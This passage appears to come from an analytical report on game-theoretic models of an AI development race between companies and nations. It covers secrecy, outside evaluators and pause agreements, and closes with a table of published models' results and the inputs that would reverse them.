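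Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a side that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other sees it and responds. In the middle range, restraint may survive only if that delay is short enough. This supports Amodei's view that outside evaluators have to come first, since they could see models that a company hasn't released. A deal with China looks less promising, because neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors examine its most advanced systems.

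Fudenberg and Koh modeled companies that care only about profit, and merely say that their results might also apply to the United States and China. A government that cared about its citizens' lives as well as its economy would have more to lose from a disaster, which should favor restraint. But it might also fear a permanent loss of power much more than a company fears losing customers.

### Which inputs reverse each result

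Most of the numerical thresholds in the table are our own calculations from the published models.

| Model | Result | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| The July 2024 simulation | Racing is slightly better than leaving the race | A risk of doom below about 11% if China builds alone; a slower United States that still wins a quarter of the time; or a chance of more than about 12% of an international project |
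| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | A mutual pause is stable if P(doom) is above 10% and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good | A bigger gain from winning, which raises the threshold to 50% if it equals the loss from doom; or too little trust that the rival will pause |
| Aarne and Petrie | An agreement lasts if cheating gives less than a 74% chance of winning | Slow detection; or a milder defeat, which lowers the threshold to 44% when L is 0.47 |
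| Roussel and colleagues | Level countries can agree to pause if L is below 0.39 | A pause that leaves a 10% risk of losing control, which lowers the limit to 0.14 |
| Tan | Countries race however bad a shared catastrophe would be | A rival that slows down in response; a lower risk of catastrophe if this country waits; or a large enough share of the prize for the loser |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Restraint can last if the risk of disaster is high enough | Slower safety research; or, at moderate risk, long delays in seeing a rival's progress |
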